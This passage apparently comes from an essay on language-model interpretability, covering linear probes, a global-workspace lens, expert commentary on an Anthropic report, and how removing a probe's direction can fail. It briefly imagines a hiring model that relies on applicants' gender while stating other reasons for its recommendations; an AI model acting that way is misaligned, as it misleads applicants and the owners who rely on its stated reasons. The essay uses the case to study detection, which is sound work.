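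Averaging over contexts could also hide some of what activations do. If a direction raises the score for "Texas" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the score in every context. A low reading would not show that the model lacks a concept, because according to the workspace theory most processing takes place outside the workspace.

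The lens can identify a concept that is ready to be put into words, but not what is being claimed about it. A high reading for "Texas" could come before "It is in Texas" or "It is not in Texas", so the lens doesn't by itself provide the thought log that Chalmers wants. It also doesn't show whether the units that make up the representation have contents of their own.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents invited experts' responses as independent perspectives. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired much of the research. They also exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey, and the researchers revised the report partly in response. Their commentary is therefore closer to a careful review than to an independent replication.

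### When useful prediction is enough

A sceptic could say that if a probe works, for example by catching dangerous requests, nobody needs to decide whether its direction is a vehicle, or whether vehicles are units or features. Nanda and colleagues (2025), whose view Joshi and colleagues discuss, would judge interpretability by results on well-chosen practical tasks that stand in for the researchers' ultimate goals.

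This is a good reply when someone only wants to predict, the new texts resemble the ones they tested, and they can keep checking the results. If a company's texts about Texas are all court rulings and it handles no other legal documents, the probe that mixes Texas with law will work well for it. Even a detector that is right 9% of the time could be useful if people review what it finds. They would read about 12 detections for every real case, instead of 1,000 tokens.

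The reply is much weaker when the texts change. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail elsewhere. Success on the rulings and recipes could not rule out that the probe was detecting legal language.

Explaining or changing a model's decision also requires more than prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and relies on their gender while giving other reasons for its recommendations. Its owner might train a probe for gender and remove the activity along the probe's direction. Kumar and colleagues warn that such methods will fail to remove the concept correctly.

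The same thing happens if we try to remove Texas with the probe trained on rulings and recipes. Removing the activity along the probe's direction changes the news report's activity from (4, 3) to (0.5, 3.5). The reading for Texas falls only from 5 to 2.5, and the reading for legal language becomes −2.5, though the report contains no legal language. The removal would still look complete on the rulings and recipes.
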